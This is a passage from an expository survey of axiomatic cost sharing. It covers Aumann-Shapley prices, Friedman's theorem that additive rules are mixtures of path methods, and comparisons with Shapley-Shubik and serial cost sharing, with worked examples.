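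With a single good, the cost-sharing equation $x\,p(F,x) = F(x)$ requires the price to be the average cost, $p(F,x) = F(x)/x$. Average cost also meets the other axioms, since it is additive, rescales correctly when the unit of measurement changes and is never negative when costs rise with output. The Aumann-Shapley formula gives the same price, because $\int_0^1 F'(tx)\,dt = F(x)/x$. With several goods there is no average cost, because one cannot add telephone calls to tonnes of freight and divide the cost by the total. Haimanko describes Aumann-Shapley prices as the natural extension of average cost to several goods, with consistency as the axiom that connects the pricing of many goods to the pricing of one.

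### Why only one mechanism satisfies them

By the theorem, the Aumann-Shapley mechanism, $p_i(F, x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(tx)\, dt$, is the only one that satisfies all five axioms on this class of cost functions. Checking that it satisfies them is easy. For example, it satisfies consistency because if $F$ depends only on the sum of the outputs, all its partial derivatives are equal, and so are their integrals. Uniqueness is harder to prove. Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, prove it by building up from cost functions for which the prices are obvious.

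Suppose a warehouse stores chairs, which take up one square metre each, and tables, which take up two. The cost depends only on the total floor space $s = x_1 + 2x_2$, say $F(x) = h(s)$. By rescaling, we can measure tables in square metres instead of pieces. Chairs and tables are then like red and blue cars, and by consistency a square metre has the same price whichever it holds. By cost sharing that price is the average cost $h(s)/s$. A chair therefore costs $h(s)/s$ and a table costs twice as much. For any positive weights $n_1, \dots, n_m$, the same argument gives

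$$F(x) = h(n_1x_1 + \dots + n_mx_m) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad p_i(F,x) = n_i\,\frac{h(s)}{s}, \qquad s = n_1x_1 + \dots + n_mx_m .$$

The argument needs positive weights, because a unit of measurement cannot be zero. A good with weight zero does not affect the cost, so its price should be zero. This property, called dummy, is not one of the five axioms, but Haimanko derives it from consistency and rescaling. Suppose $F$ does not vary with good $j$. Replace good $j$ by two goods, each with demand $x_j$, and substitute one third of the first quantity plus two thirds of the second for the quantity of good $j$ in the cost function. By consistency and rescaling, their prices are $\frac13p_j$ and $\frac23p_j$. Neither good affects the cost, so they are interchangeable and must have the same price, which implies $p_j = 0$.

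The next step is to get from weighted sums to polynomials. Every polynomial with no constant term is a combination of powers of weighted sums, with non-negative whole numbers as weights, so additivity determines its prices. The function $x_1^2x_2$, with demands $(1,2)$, shows how this works:

$$6x_1^2x_2 = (2x_1+x_2)^3 - 2(x_1+x_2)^3 - 6x_1^3 + x_2^3 .$$

In the first term the two goods contribute 2 each to a weighted sum of 4, so they split the cost of 64 equally, 32 each. In $(x_1+x_2)^3$ they contribute 1 and 2, so they split 27 into 9 and 18. Good 1 bears the whole of $x_1^3 = 1$, and good 2 the whole of $x_2^3 = 8$. The cost shares for $x_1^2x_2$ are therefore

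$$\frac{32 - 18 - 6}{6} = \frac43 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{32 - 36 + 8}{6} = \frac23 .$$

Integrating along the straight line gave the same attributions earlier. This calculation used only average costs and addition, without a derivative or a path.

The last step extends the result from polynomials to all smooth costs, and it needs positivity. Suppose every partial derivative of $F$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value at all outputs up to $x$. Let $R(x) = x_1 + \dots + x_m$, the cost function under which every unit costs 1. Then $\varepsilon R - F$ and $\varepsilon R + F$ are both non-decreasing in every good. By positivity their prices are not negative, and by additivity

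$$-\varepsilon\, p_i(R, x) \le p_i(F, x) \le \varepsilon\, p_i(R, x).$$

Consistency and cost sharing give $p_i(R,x) = 1$, so no price under $F$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. Additivity justifies multiplying $R$ by $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is rational, which is enough here. Cost functions with nearly equal derivatives therefore have nearly equal prices. For any continuously differentiable $F$, there are polynomials that approximate $F$ and its first derivatives arbitrarily closely over the range up to $x$. The prices under $F$ must be the limits of the prices under these polynomials, and those limits are the Aumann-Shapley prices.

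Samet and Tauman allow cost functions that fall as well as rise, and remark that non-decreasing functions alone would be enough for their results.

### What cost sharing contributes

Samet and Tauman's main interest was in what remains if prices need not cover the cost. They proved that a mechanism satisfies additivity, rescaling, consistency and positivity if and only if there is a non-negative measure $\mu$ on $[0,1]$, the same for all cost functions, such that

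$$p_i(F, x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(tx)\, d\mu(t).$$

The price of a good is a weighted combination of its marginal costs along the straight line, and $\mu$ gives the weights.

Most of the proof carries over, but the case of one good needs a new argument, because without cost sharing the price need not equal average cost. At output 1, the price depends on $F$ only through the derivative $F'$, is additive in $F'$, and is non-negative whenever $F'$ is. By the Riesz representation theorem, any such rule on continuous functions is an integral against a unique non-negative measure. Rescaling extends the formula to other outputs, and weighted sums extend it to several goods.

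Spreading the weight evenly over $t \in [0,1]$ gives Aumann-Shapley prices. Putting it all at $t = 1$ gives marginal-cost prices, so every unit is priced at the cost added by the last one. For $F = x_1^2x_2$ and demands $(1,2)$, the marginal costs at the point $tx$ are $4t^2$ and $t^2$, and the total cost to recover is 2.

| Weight on the line | Price of good 1 | Price of good 2 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
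| Even from $t=0$ to $t=1$ | 4/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| All at $t = 1$ (marginal cost) | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| All at $t = \frac12$ | 1 | 1/4 | 1.5 |

All these mechanisms evaluate derivatives only on the straight line from zero to $x$, so the four axioms are enough to determine the path. Cost sharing then determines the weights along it. For one good at output 1, it requires $\int_0^1 F'(t)\,d\mu(t) = F(1) = \int_0^1 F'(t)\,dt$ for every $F$, which holds only if $\mu$ is uniform on $[0,1]$.

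Strengthening positivity selects a different member of the family. Suppose prices must be non-negative whenever $F$ is non-decreasing near $x$, even if it decreases at lower outputs. If $F$ is constant near $x$, the axiom applies to both $F$ and $-F$, so every price must be zero. But a cost function can rise steeply at low outputs and still be constant near $x$, so $\mu$ cannot put any weight below $t = 1$. Prices must therefore equal marginal cost times a constant, which is 1 if a good that always costs 1 per unit has price 1. No constant makes these prices cover the cost of every $F$, so requiring prices to depend only on costs near $x$ rules out cost sharing.

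### Doing without additivity

Samet and Tauman also showed how to replace additivity with two axioms that have a more direct economic meaning. Aggregation requires the price of a package containing one unit each of two goods to be the sum of their prices. Separability requires that if a firm makes cars and shoes independently in separate plants, the prices of cars depend only on the cost function for cars, and likewise for shoes.

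To derive additivity, let $F = G + H$ and imagine two copies of every good, one that affects only $G$ and one that affects only $H$. By separability, the first copies have their prices under $G$ and the second copies their prices under $H$. If we package each good's two copies together, the packages have cost function $G + H = F$, so by aggregation each good's price under $F$ is the sum of its prices under $G$ and $H$.

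Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, replaced additivity with a condition about incentives. Product managers in a firm can change how their goods are made, and an accounting method may reward them for the wrong changes. Young's monotonicity principle is that if the marginal cost of a product falls uniformly, its unit charge must not rise:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \le \frac{\partial G}{\partial x_i} \text{ at all outputs up to } x \quad \Longrightarrow \quad p_i(F,x) \le p_i(G,x).$$

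Some plausible methods fail this test, such as charging in proportion to marginal cost and scaling the charges to cover the total. Suppose product 1 costs $x_1^2$, product 2 costs $x_2$, and a firm makes one unit of each. The marginal costs are 2 and 1 and the total is 2, so the charge for product 1 is $\frac43$. The next year, the manager of product 1 cuts its marginal costs by 10 per cent at every output, while the unit cost of product 2 rises from 1 to 4. The marginal costs are now 1.8 and 4 and the total is 4.9, so the charge for product 1 rises to about 1.52 even though the product has become cheaper to make. Its Aumann-Shapley price falls from 1 to 0.9.

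Young proved that the Aumann-Shapley mechanism is the only symmetric method of allocating costs that satisfies monotonicity. Monotonicity is stronger than positivity, which restricts how prices differ between two cost functions only when the marginal costs of all goods move in the same direction. Monotonicity applies to the price of good $i$ whenever the marginal costs of good $i$ move in one direction, so that price can depend only on those marginal costs.

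According to Tauman's survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), the theorem grew out of an earlier result for games with finitely many players. Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982) showed that the Shapley value is the only symmetric rule that divides the whole worth and never reduces a player's payment when that player's contributions to all coalitions rise or stay the same. Under such a rule, a player who makes the same contributions in two games receives the same payment in both. The proof writes any game as a symmetric game minus positive multiples of unanimity games and uses induction on the number of unanimity games subtracted. If a player is outside the coalition of one of these unanimity games, dropping that term leaves the player's contributions unchanged, so the induction hypothesis gives the player's payment. The remaining players belong to all the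 coalitions, so they are interchangeable and split the rest equally.

The argument takes one step for the glove game, which equals the symmetric game in which any two players are worth 1 and all three are worth 2, minus the unanimity game of the two right-glove owners. In the symmetric game, each player gets $\frac23$. Player 1, who owns the left glove, contributes the same amounts in both games and so also gets $\frac23$ in the glove game. The other two players split the remaining $\frac13$.

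Young judged the condition that payments depend only on contributions to be much weaker than the dummy and linearity axioms together, and only slightly stronger than dummy alone. People who reject additivity as an axiom because they think it concerns bookkeeping rather than fairness are still committed to the Aumann-Shapley rule if they accept Young's condition.

### Splitting and merging demands

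When goods come in whole units, the discrete version of the rule treats each unit as a player, computes the Shapley value and charges each agent the total for their units. Sprumont characterised this version by additivity, dummy and No Merging or Splitting in *Aumann-Shapley Pricing* (2004), a working paper he later revised and published as *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method* (2005). No Merging or Splitting requires that agents never gain by splitting one demand among several names or combining several demands under one.

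Suppose three people each want one unit of the same good, and the cost is the cube of the total number of units, 27 in all. By symmetry each pays 9. If two of them pose as a single customer, the Shapley-Shubik rule charges this customer the average of the cost it adds when it comes first, 8, and when it comes last, 26. The pair then pays 17 instead of 18, and the third person pays 10 instead of 9. The discrete Aumann-Shapley rule still charges 9 per unit, so the pair gains nothing by merging.

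The condition plays much the same role as consistency does for continuous goods, but it is based on how agents could manipulate their cost shares rather than on what counts as the same good. It also implies symmetry. Bahel and Trudeau (2013) observe in *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation* that renaming an agent is a special case of splitting, in which a single new agent takes over the demand. If names don't affect cost shares, agents with equal demands and the same effect on costs must pay the same.

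They also show that keeping the splitting agent's total payment unchanged isn't enough. In one of their examples, agent 1 pays 4 before and after splitting, but the split lowers agent 2's share from 2 to 1. Agent 2 would therefore gain by paying agent 1 anything less than 1 to split. Ruling out such deals requires that a split leave everyone else's share unchanged.

Bahel and Trudeau work in a wider setting, in which costs depend on who takes part as well as on how much they demand. For instance, a country may order no gas but let a pipeline cross its territory. In this setting, infinitely many of the rules they consider are immune to splitting and merging demands. They obtain a unique rule by also ruling out manipulations in which agents understate their technology. This rule is a version of Aumann-Shapley that never pays agents for contributing technology.

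### Potentials, and prices without symmetry

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, characterised the Shapley value by assigning each game a single number, called the potential, such that the players' marginal contributions to it add up to the worth of the whole group. Only one potential satisfies this condition, and the marginal contributions to it are the Shapley value. In the glove game, the potential is 0 for a single player and for the two right-glove owners, and $\frac12$ for each pair that can sell gloves. For all three players it must be $\frac23$, because the contributions are then $\frac23$, $\frac16$ and $\frac16$, which add up to 1.

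McLean, Pazgal and Sharkey (2004), in *Potential, Consistency, and Cost Allocation Prices*, developed the idea for cost functions. In the smooth case we can look for a function $Q$ of the demands whose partial derivatives serve as prices and cover the cost:

$$\sum_{i=1}^m x_i\, \frac{\partial Q}{\partial x_i}(x) = F(x), \qquad Q(0) = 0 .$$

Along the line from 0 to $x$, this equation says that $Q(tx)$ changes at the rate $F(tx)/t$. Integrating gives the only smooth solution, and differentiating that solution gives its prices:

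$$Q(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{F(tx)}{t}\, dt, \qquad \frac{\partial Q}{\partial x_i}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(tx)\, dt .$$

So the Aumann-Shapley prices are the only prices that cover the cost and are the partial derivatives of a single smooth function, the potential. For $F = x_1^2x_2$ the potential is $\frac13x_1^2x_2$, and its partial derivatives at $(1,2)$ are again $\frac43$ and $\frac13$.

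"Consistency" means something different in this work than in the red and blue car example. Suppose some players take their payments and leave, and the rest face a reduced game that accounts for what the departed players received. Hart and Mas-Colell call a rule consistent if it gives the remaining players the same payments in the reduced game as in the original. McLean and colleagues define a reduced cost function for the same purpose. Consistency in this sense does not require equal treatment, and Hart and Mas-Colell found that it leads to weighted Shapley values. In a unanimity game, these values divide the worth in proportion to fixed positive weights instead of equally.

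McLean and colleagues characterise both the symmetric and the weighted Aumann-Shapley prices. With weight $w_i$ for good $i$, the potential equation becomes $\sum_i w_i x_i\, \partial Q/\partial x_i = F$ and the price is $w_i\, \partial Q/\partial x_i$. The same steps as before give

$$p_i(F,x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(t^{w_1}x_1, \dots, t^{w_m}x_m\big)\, w_i\, t^{w_i - 1}\, dt .$$

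This is a path method, but its path is straight only if all the weights are equal. With two goods, demands $(1,2)$ and weights 1 and $k$, the path is the curve $(t, 2t^k)$. As shown earlier, varying $k$ gives every division of the cost of $x_1^2x_2$ between $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$.

Weighted prices still satisfy cost sharing, additivity, rescaling and positivity. They fail the consistency axiom for goods that are the same for cost purposes. Let the cost of red and blue cars be $(x_1+x_2)^2$, with one of each, and give red weight 1 and blue weight 2. The prices are

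$$p_1 = \int_0^1 2(t + t^2)\, dt = \frac53, \qquad p_2 = \int_0^1 2(t+t^2)\cdot 2t\, dt = \frac73 .$$

These prices cover the cost of 4, but the blue car is priced 40 per cent higher than the red car, even though the factory makes both the same way. Swapping the weights swaps the prices, and nothing in the cost function favours either assignment.

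## Friedman's theorem that additive rules are mixtures of path methods

Dropping the consistency axiom admits the weighted Aumann-Shapley prices, each with its own path. If rescaling is dropped as well, the rule must satisfy only additivity and dummy. The economist Eric Friedman showed in *Paths in Additive Cost Sharing* (1997) that every such rule is a weighted average of path methods, possibly infinitely many of them. He returned to the result in a 1999 working paper, and his 2004 article contains what he calls a direct proof.

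### The theorem and its conditions

Let $a$ be a vector of positive numbers that sets the largest possible demands. The theorem is about cost functions $F$ on the box $[0,a]$ that meet three conditions:

- $F$ is continuously differentiable.
- $F$ never falls when a demand rises.
- $F(0) = 0$.

It is about rules $A$ that meet three more, for every such $F$ and every demand vector $x$ in the box:

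- The baseline is zero.
- No cost share is negative.
- The cost shares add up to $F(x)$.

Such a rule satisfies additivity and dummy if and only if, for each $x$, there is a probability measure $\mu^x$ on the monotone paths from 0 to $x$ such that

$$A_i(x,F) = \int A_i^{\gamma}(x,F)\, d\mu^x(\gamma) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every cost function } F.$$

Lundstrom and colleagues state the theorem in this form, but with linearity in place of additivity, and note that Friedman needed only additivity. Sun and Sundararajan state more briefly that any cost sharing method that satisfies dummy and additivity is a path method. This is accurate as long as "cost sharing method" implies the other conditions, which it no longer does when the function is a neural network.

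The measure may depend on $x$ but not on $F$, and the measures for different demands need not be related. For example, a rule that follows the straight line when all demands are below 5 and serves agent 1 first otherwise is still a mixture of path methods.

### Why the theorem holds

Monotone path methods satisfy all the conditions, and averaging preserves them. The converse is easiest to see in terms of network flows, which Moulin and Vohra used for demands in whole units.

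Suppose that two cost functions $F$ and $G$ have the same partial derivative in $x_1$ everywhere. Their difference $H = F - G$ does not depend on $x_1$, but it may not be a cost function, because it may fall as other demands rise. To repair this, let $R = x_2 + \dots + x_n$ and choose a number $K$ so large that $H + KR$ never falls. Then

$$F + KR = G + (H + KR),$$

and every term is a cost function. Agent 1 pays nothing for $KR$ or for $H + KR$, by dummy, so by additivity agent 1 pays the same under $F$ as under $G$. Each agent's share therefore depends only on the partial derivative of $F$ in that agent's own good.

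The share is also additive in this derivative, and non-negative whenever the derivative is. These are the properties that let Samet and Tauman apply the Riesz representation theorem to a single good. Here the theorem supplies, for each agent $i$, a non-negative measure $\mu_i$ on the box such that

$$A_i(x,F) = \int \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\, d\mu_i .$$

If the cost is the number of units of good $i$, agent $i$ pays $x_i$, so the total weight of $\mu_i$ is $x_i$. None of this weight lies at outputs that exceed the demands, because if a cost function is zero at all outputs up to $x$, the shares sum to zero. Since no share is negative, every share is then zero.

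Completeness connects the separate measures:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \int \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\, d\mu_i = F(x) - F(0).$$

This equation holds for every cost function, and also for smooth functions that decrease in places, because adding a large enough multiple of $x_1 + \dots + x_n$ turns them into cost functions. It describes a steady flow, like one litre of water per second entering the box at 0 and leaving at $x$, where $\mu_i$ measures how much water moves in direction $i$ at each location. If $F$ is 1 inside some region away from both points and drops to 0 just outside, the right-hand side is zero, so as much water leaves the region as enters it. Since every $\mu_i$ is non-negative, the water never moves towards a lower output of any good.

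The last step is to split the flow into paths. On a finite grid, a route starts at 0 and follows edges with positive flow. Flow that enters any grid point other than $x$ also leaves it, so the route can continue until it reaches $x$, and it cannot loop because every edge goes up. Subtracting the smallest amount on the route from each of its edges leaves a smaller flow with at least one more empty edge, so repeating this uses up the whole flow after finitely many rounds. The routes are monotone paths, and the amounts subtracted are their weights. For continuous demands, finer and finer grids give a sequence of such mixtures. A limiting mixture exists because the monotone paths that raise total output at a constant rate form a compact set.

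Non-negative shares are what force the paths to be monotone. Suppose agent 1 wants one unit, agent 2 wants two, and the plant needs an extra machine, costing 1, once total output passes 1.5. (Spreading the cost over a short interval makes $F$ differentiable.) Consider a path that doubles back:

| Movement | Total output | Machine | Who is charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 rises to 1 | 0 to 1 | not needed | nobody |
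| Good 2 rises to 1 | 1 to 2 | bought | agent 2 pays 1 |
| Good 1 falls to 0 | 2 to 1 | returned | agent 1 receives 1 |
| Good 2 rises to 2 | 1 to 2 | bought again | agent 2 pays 1 |
| Good 1 rises to 1 | 2 to 3 | already there | nobody |

Agent 2 pays 2 for a machine that costs 1, and agent 1 receives 1 for ordering a unit. The path method still satisfies completeness, additivity and dummy, so only the requirement that shares be nonnegative excludes it.

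*Partially symmetric values* (Haimanko, 2000) proves a parallel theorem for games with a continuum of players. It assumes symmetry only among players of the same type and shows that, when each type has uncountably many members, the values are path values and mixtures of them. If we treat the units of each good as players of one type, symmetry among units of the same good is enough to give path methods and their mixtures, but singling out the straight-line path also requires symmetry between units of different goods.

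### The same rule from different paths

The argument determines the flow uniquely, but one flow can split into paths in several ways. An example uses $F = x_1^2x_2$ with demands $(2,2)$ and the four paths that go through $(1,1)$ and change one good at a time.

| From (0,0) to (1,1) | From (1,1) to (2,2) | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| good 1 first | good 1 first | 3 | 5 |
| good 2 first | good 2 first | 7 | 1 |
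| good 1 first | good 2 first | 6 | 2 |
| good 2 first | good 1 first | 4 | 4 |

An equal mixture of the top two paths charges the agents 5 and 3, and so does an equal mixture of the bottom two, which are the top two with their continuations exchanged at $(1,1)$. The two mixtures agree for every cost function because they put the same weights on the same path segments.

The Aumann-Shapley rule can be represented as a mixture of path methods in only one way, with all the weight on the straight-line path. Giving weight to any other path would put some of the flow off that line. By the same reasoning, every rule that uses a single path has only one representation.

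Exchanges of this kind also affect the paths that switch inputs one at a time, once there are at least four inputs. The orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 4, 3 both pass through the point where only inputs 1 and 2 have moved, so they can exchange continuations and become 1, 2, 4, 3 and 2, 1, 3, 4. Sun and Sundararajan proved a finite version of Friedman's theorem for multilinear functions that holds for any baseline and for functions that decrease as well as increase. Instead of non-negative shares, it assumes that an input's attribution has the same sign as its displacement whenever $F$ is non-decreasing in that input between the baseline and the input. It also strengthens the dummy axiom, so that an input gets zero if $F$ does not depend on it between the baseline and the input, even if $F$ depends on it elsewhere. The rules that satisfy its axioms are mixtures of switching orders, with weights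 that may change with the baseline and the input.

In their proof, a unit flow along the edges of a $k$-dimensional cube has $k2^{k-1} - 2^k + 1$ free parameters. For $k = 3$ this is 5, and the weights on the six orders also have 5 free parameters, since they must sum to 1. For $k = 4$ the flow has 17 free parameters and the weights on the 24 orders have 23, so different weights can give the same flow. For example, the Shapley-Shubik rule for four inputs is an equal mixture of all 24 orders, and also of a suitably chosen 12. To choose the 12, it is enough to keep two orders for each pair of inputs that could move before the other two, where the two orders differ in which input goes first and which goes third.

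### Restricting the paths

The most lopsided rules are generated by single paths, because these are the extreme cases. Friedman observed that the rule minimizing any concave functional over the set of rules must be path generated, since the functional's value at an average of rules cannot be lower than its lowest value among those rules. One can therefore find such rules by optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best path.

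For example, suppose the marginal cost of each good rises with the output of the others. To charge agent 1 as little as possible, we produce agent 1's good first, while its marginal cost is lowest. For $F = x_1^2x_2$ this path charges agent 1 nothing, as shown at the start. Minimising the payment of agent 2 next, then agent 3 and so on, gives a complete order in which to serve the agents. Friedman used this to characterise the random order methods, which are mixtures of such orders, in a new way.

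He also studied a strict version of marginality, the principle that an agent's share should follow that agent's own marginal costs. None of the standard methods satisfy it, but two that he constructed from infinitely many paths do. A method based on a single path uses marginal costs only along that path, so a change in marginal cost elsewhere doesn't affect what anyone pays.

Other axioms limit the freedom to choose a new mixture for every demand vector. Under scale invariance, which is the rescaling axiom applied to cost shares, a path to one demand vector determines the paths to all the others, because a change of units stretches the path along with the demands. For instance, the curve $(t, t^k)$ in the unit square becomes $(x_1t, x_2t^k)$ for demands $(x_1, x_2)$. Demand monotonicity requires that an agent who demands more never pays less. A production plan meets this condition if it follows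 the same schedule for all demands, except that each good stops when its demand is met. An agent who demands more then pays the same charges as before, plus any later ones.

Friedman proved that paths with the relevant property generate each of these two classes of rules. The main theorem does not imply this, because a rule can have several representations, and a scale-invariant rule could be a mixture of paths that are not scale invariant. The result guarantees that such a rule can also be written as a mixture of scale-invariant paths. Friedman and Moulin, in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, found that the two axioms together leave only the random order methods.

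### From two agents to many

Another group of axioms compares problems with different numbers of agents. One of these, dummy consistency, requires that removing an agent who does not affect the cost leave everyone else's share unchanged. Friedman describes the axiom as quite mild, but it can determine a rule for any number of agents from the rule's behaviour with two.

Suppose a rule agrees with Aumann-Shapley for two agents, and a third agent arrives. If the cost depends only on goods 1 and 2, agent 3 is a dummy, so agents 1 and 2 must pay their Aumann-Shapley shares. This is possible for all such costs only if every path in the mixture raises goods 1 and 2 in proportion to their demands. The same is true of every other pair, so every path must be the straight line. Friedman showed that the Aumann-Shapley and serial rules are each the only additive, dummy-consistent extension of their two-agent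 versions.

The Shapley-Shubik rule has several extensions, because how often one agent precedes another in each pair does not determine how often each complete order occurs. Suppose a rule puts half the weight on the order 1, 2, 3 and half on the order 3, 2, 1. In every pair, each agent comes first half the time, just as under the Shapley-Shubik rule. But if the cost is $x_1x_2x_3$ and each agent wants one unit, the whole cost arises when the last agent is served. Agents 1 and 3 therefore pay $\frac12$ each and agent 2 pays nothing, whereas the Shapley-Shubik rule charges everyone $\frac13$. *Asymmetric Cost Sharing mechanisms* (Friedman, 2012) later studied rules that apply axioms to subsets of agents and found that combinations of symmetric mechanisms can be extremely asymmetric.

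In the 2004 article, Friedman singles out the Shapley-Shubik rule among these extensions by requiring anonymity and scale invariance. Anonymity alone does not single it out among dummy-consistent rules. Suppose we serve the agents by size of demand, smallest first half the time and largest first the other half, and break ties at random. This rule does not depend on the agents' names, and every pair still pays its Shapley-Shubik shares. But with demands of 1, 2 and 3 units, the agent who wants 2 pays nothing towards the cost $x_1x_2x_3$. Changing the units of measurement can change which demand is in the middle, so scale invariance excludes the rule.

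Full consistency also covers agents who affect the cost. As in Hart and Mas-Colell's axiom, the others' shares must stay the same after these agents pay and leave. Friedman proved that a condition on paths called associativity is sufficient for this, and used it to show that the Aumann-Shapley, Shapley-Shubik and serial rules are consistent. He also proved that every additive rule that is dummy consistent and demand monotonic is consistent. His *Weak and strong consistency in additive cost sharing* compares this standard axiom with an extremely weak one, for which a looser condition on paths, separability, is enough.

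The two axioms still differ. The equal mixture of the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 is dummy consistent and demand monotonic, so it is consistent in Friedman's sense. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's definition, agent 1 would pay $\frac12$ and leave the others with the cost function $\frac12x_2x_3$, which the two-agent rule divides into $\frac14$ each. The mixture instead charges agents 2 and 3 0 and $\frac12$, respectively, so the two definitions must calculate the remaining cost differently.

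Paths also connect cost sharing to rationing, which means dividing a limited supply among people with claims on it. As the supply grows from 0 until it covers every claim, the amounts that people receive trace a monotone path from 0 to their claims. If the claims are 1 and 2 units and the supply is 2, proportional rationing gives $\frac23$ and $\frac43$, and uniform rationing gives 1 each. Priority rationing gives 1 each if the smaller claimant comes first, and 0 and 2 otherwise. In *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, Moulin (2002) matched proportional rationing with the Aumann-Shapley rule, uniform rationing with the serial rule and random priority with the Shapley-Shubik rule. He left open a question about consistency, which *Consistent cost sharing* (2012) answered with a new definition of consistency. Under that definition, each additive and consistent cost sharing rule corresponds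 to a monotonic and consistent rationing method.

### Whole units without dummy

Some common ways of charging deliberately violate the dummy axiom. A postal service may charge the same for rural and urban letters although rural delivery costs more. Moulin and Vohra use this example to illustrate the alternative principle that users with equal demands should pay the same, whatever costs they cause. Their theorem for whole units covers both this principle and dummy, because it assumes only additivity, non-negative shares and completeness.

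Without the dummy axiom, the extreme rules are labelled chains. A chain is a sequence of demand vectors that rises from 0 to $x$, and a single step may add several units of several goods. Each step is labelled with one agent, who pays the increase in cost, and consecutive steps must have different labels. An agent may pay for a step that adds none of their own demand.

With two agents who want one unit each, there are six labelled chains. Suppose serving only agent 1 costs 2, serving only agent 2 costs 5, and serving both costs 6.

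| Steps | Who pays for each step | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays | Satisfies dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both units together | agent 1 | 6 | 0 | no |
| both units together | agent 2 | 0 | 6 | no |
| unit 1, then unit 2 | agent 1, then agent 2 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| unit 1, then unit 2 | agent 2, then agent 1 | 4 | 2 | no |
| unit 2, then unit 1 | agent 2, then agent 1 | 1 | 5 | yes |
| unit 2, then unit 1 | agent 1, then agent 2 | 5 | 1 | no |

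Every additive rule for this problem is a weighted average of the six. For example, splitting the cost equally is an equal mixture of the top two. More generally, charging in proportion to demand is the mixture with weight $x_i/\sum_j x_j$ on the chain in which agent $i$ pays for the single step.

The dummy axiom rules out every chain except those in which each step raises one agent's demand and that agent pays for it. The remaining chains are paths, and Yuntong Wang proved in 1999 that mixtures of them are exactly the additive rules that satisfy dummy. Moulin and Vohra obtain the same class from the apparently weaker condition that an agent pays the whole cost when no other agent affects it.

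Their argument uses the fact that no agent can pay more than the whole cost, so if an average of chains charges one agent everything, each chain in the average must do so too. For any step that raises the demand for good $j$, there is a cost function that equals 1 when the output of good $j$ is at least its level after that step and 0 otherwise. Only agent $j$ affects this cost, so the step must carry agent $j$'s label. Each step has only one label, so it cannot raise the demand for two goods.

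The Dummy axiom also makes the flow unique. A rule that charges agent 1 the whole cost satisfies the other conditions, but every unit flow from 0 to $x$ represents it, because agent 1 pays for every step on any route.

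## Three rules compared: Aumann-Shapley, Shapley-Shubik and serial cost sharing

Friedman lists the Aumann-Shapley, Shapley-Shubik and serial rules as standard mixtures of path methods. Each extends a way of splitting the cost $c(T)$ of a single good, where $T$ is the total quantity demanded. For a single good, the Aumann-Shapley rule charges everyone the average cost per unit. The Shapley-Shubik rule treats each person's whole demand as one player and charges the person that player's Shapley value. The serial rule charges people equally for the quantities that they all want, and charges the rest to those who want more.

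### Serial cost sharing for one good

Scott Shenker introduced the serial rule in 1990. Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, studied it for a group that shares a technology with decreasing returns, so that each extra unit costs more than the one before. Order the demands from smallest to largest, $q_1 \le \dots \le q_n$. Agent 1 pays $c(nq_1)/n$, an equal share of what it would cost if everyone wanted $q_1$. Each later agent pays what the previous agent pays, plus an equal share of the next increase in cost:

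$$A_i = A_{i-1} + \frac{c(Q_i) - c(Q_{i-1})}{n-i+1}, \qquad Q_i = q_1 + \dots + q_{i-1} + (n-i+1)\,q_i .$$

Suppose three households share a well and want 1, 2 and 3 units of water, and supplying a total of $T$ units costs $c(T) = T^2$. Supplying 1 unit to each household costs 9, so each pays 3. Raising households 2 and 3 to 2 units each brings the total to 5 units and adds 16 to the cost, so those two pay 8 more each. Household 3 alone pays the 11 added by its last unit. The bills under serial cost sharing are therefore 3, 11 and 22, compared with 6, 12 and 18 under average-cost pricing.

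Suppose household 3 fills a swimming pool and demands 10 units. The average cost rises from 6 to 13 per unit, so under average-cost pricing household 1 pays 13 instead of 6 for the same amount of water. Under the serial rule, the first two households still pay 3 and 11, and household 3 pays the remaining 155.

According to Téjédo and Truchon (2001), in *Serial Cost Sharing in Multidimensional Contexts*, serial cost sharing is the only rule for one good under which users with equal demands pay equal shares and no user's share depends on the size of larger demands. In the well example, these two conditions determine every bill. If we cut all demands to 1, household 1's bill cannot change, and the three households split the total cost of 9 equally, so household 1 pays 3. If we instead cut only household 3's demand, to 2, the total cost is 25. Household 1 still pays 3, and the other two now have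 equal demands, so they pay 11 each. Restoring household 3's full demand does not change the first two bills, so household 3 pays the rest.

With increasing returns, the same independence works against small users. If $c(T) = \sqrt{T}$ and two households want 1 and 8 units, average-cost pricing charges the smaller one 0.33 and the serial rule charges it 0.71. The large order makes water cheaper per unit, but the small household's serial charge would be the same if the other household wanted only 1 unit.

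### Several goods

Friedman and Moulin extended the serial rule to goods of different kinds. Production of every good starts at the same time and runs at the same speed, and each good stops when its demand is met:

$$\gamma_i(t) = \min(t, x_i).$$

For a single good, this gives Moulin and Shenker's formula, because all the agents still being served receive units at the same speed and marginal cost. For several goods, agent $i$'s share does not depend on the size of any demand above $x_i$, because agent $i$ pays nothing after time $x_i$ and production until then is the same however large those demands are.

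Martin Shubik proposed the Shapley-Shubik rule for cost sharing in 1962. It requires only the cost of meeting the full demands of each group of agents, whereas the Aumann-Shapley and serial rules require marginal costs all along their paths.

The function $x_1^2x_2$ could be the cost of digging a tunnel with a square cross-section. Agent 1 needs it to be $x_1$ metres wide, agent 2 needs it to be $x_2$ metres long, and each cubic metre costs 1. With demands $(1,2)$, the serial path first goes from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, where the agents pay

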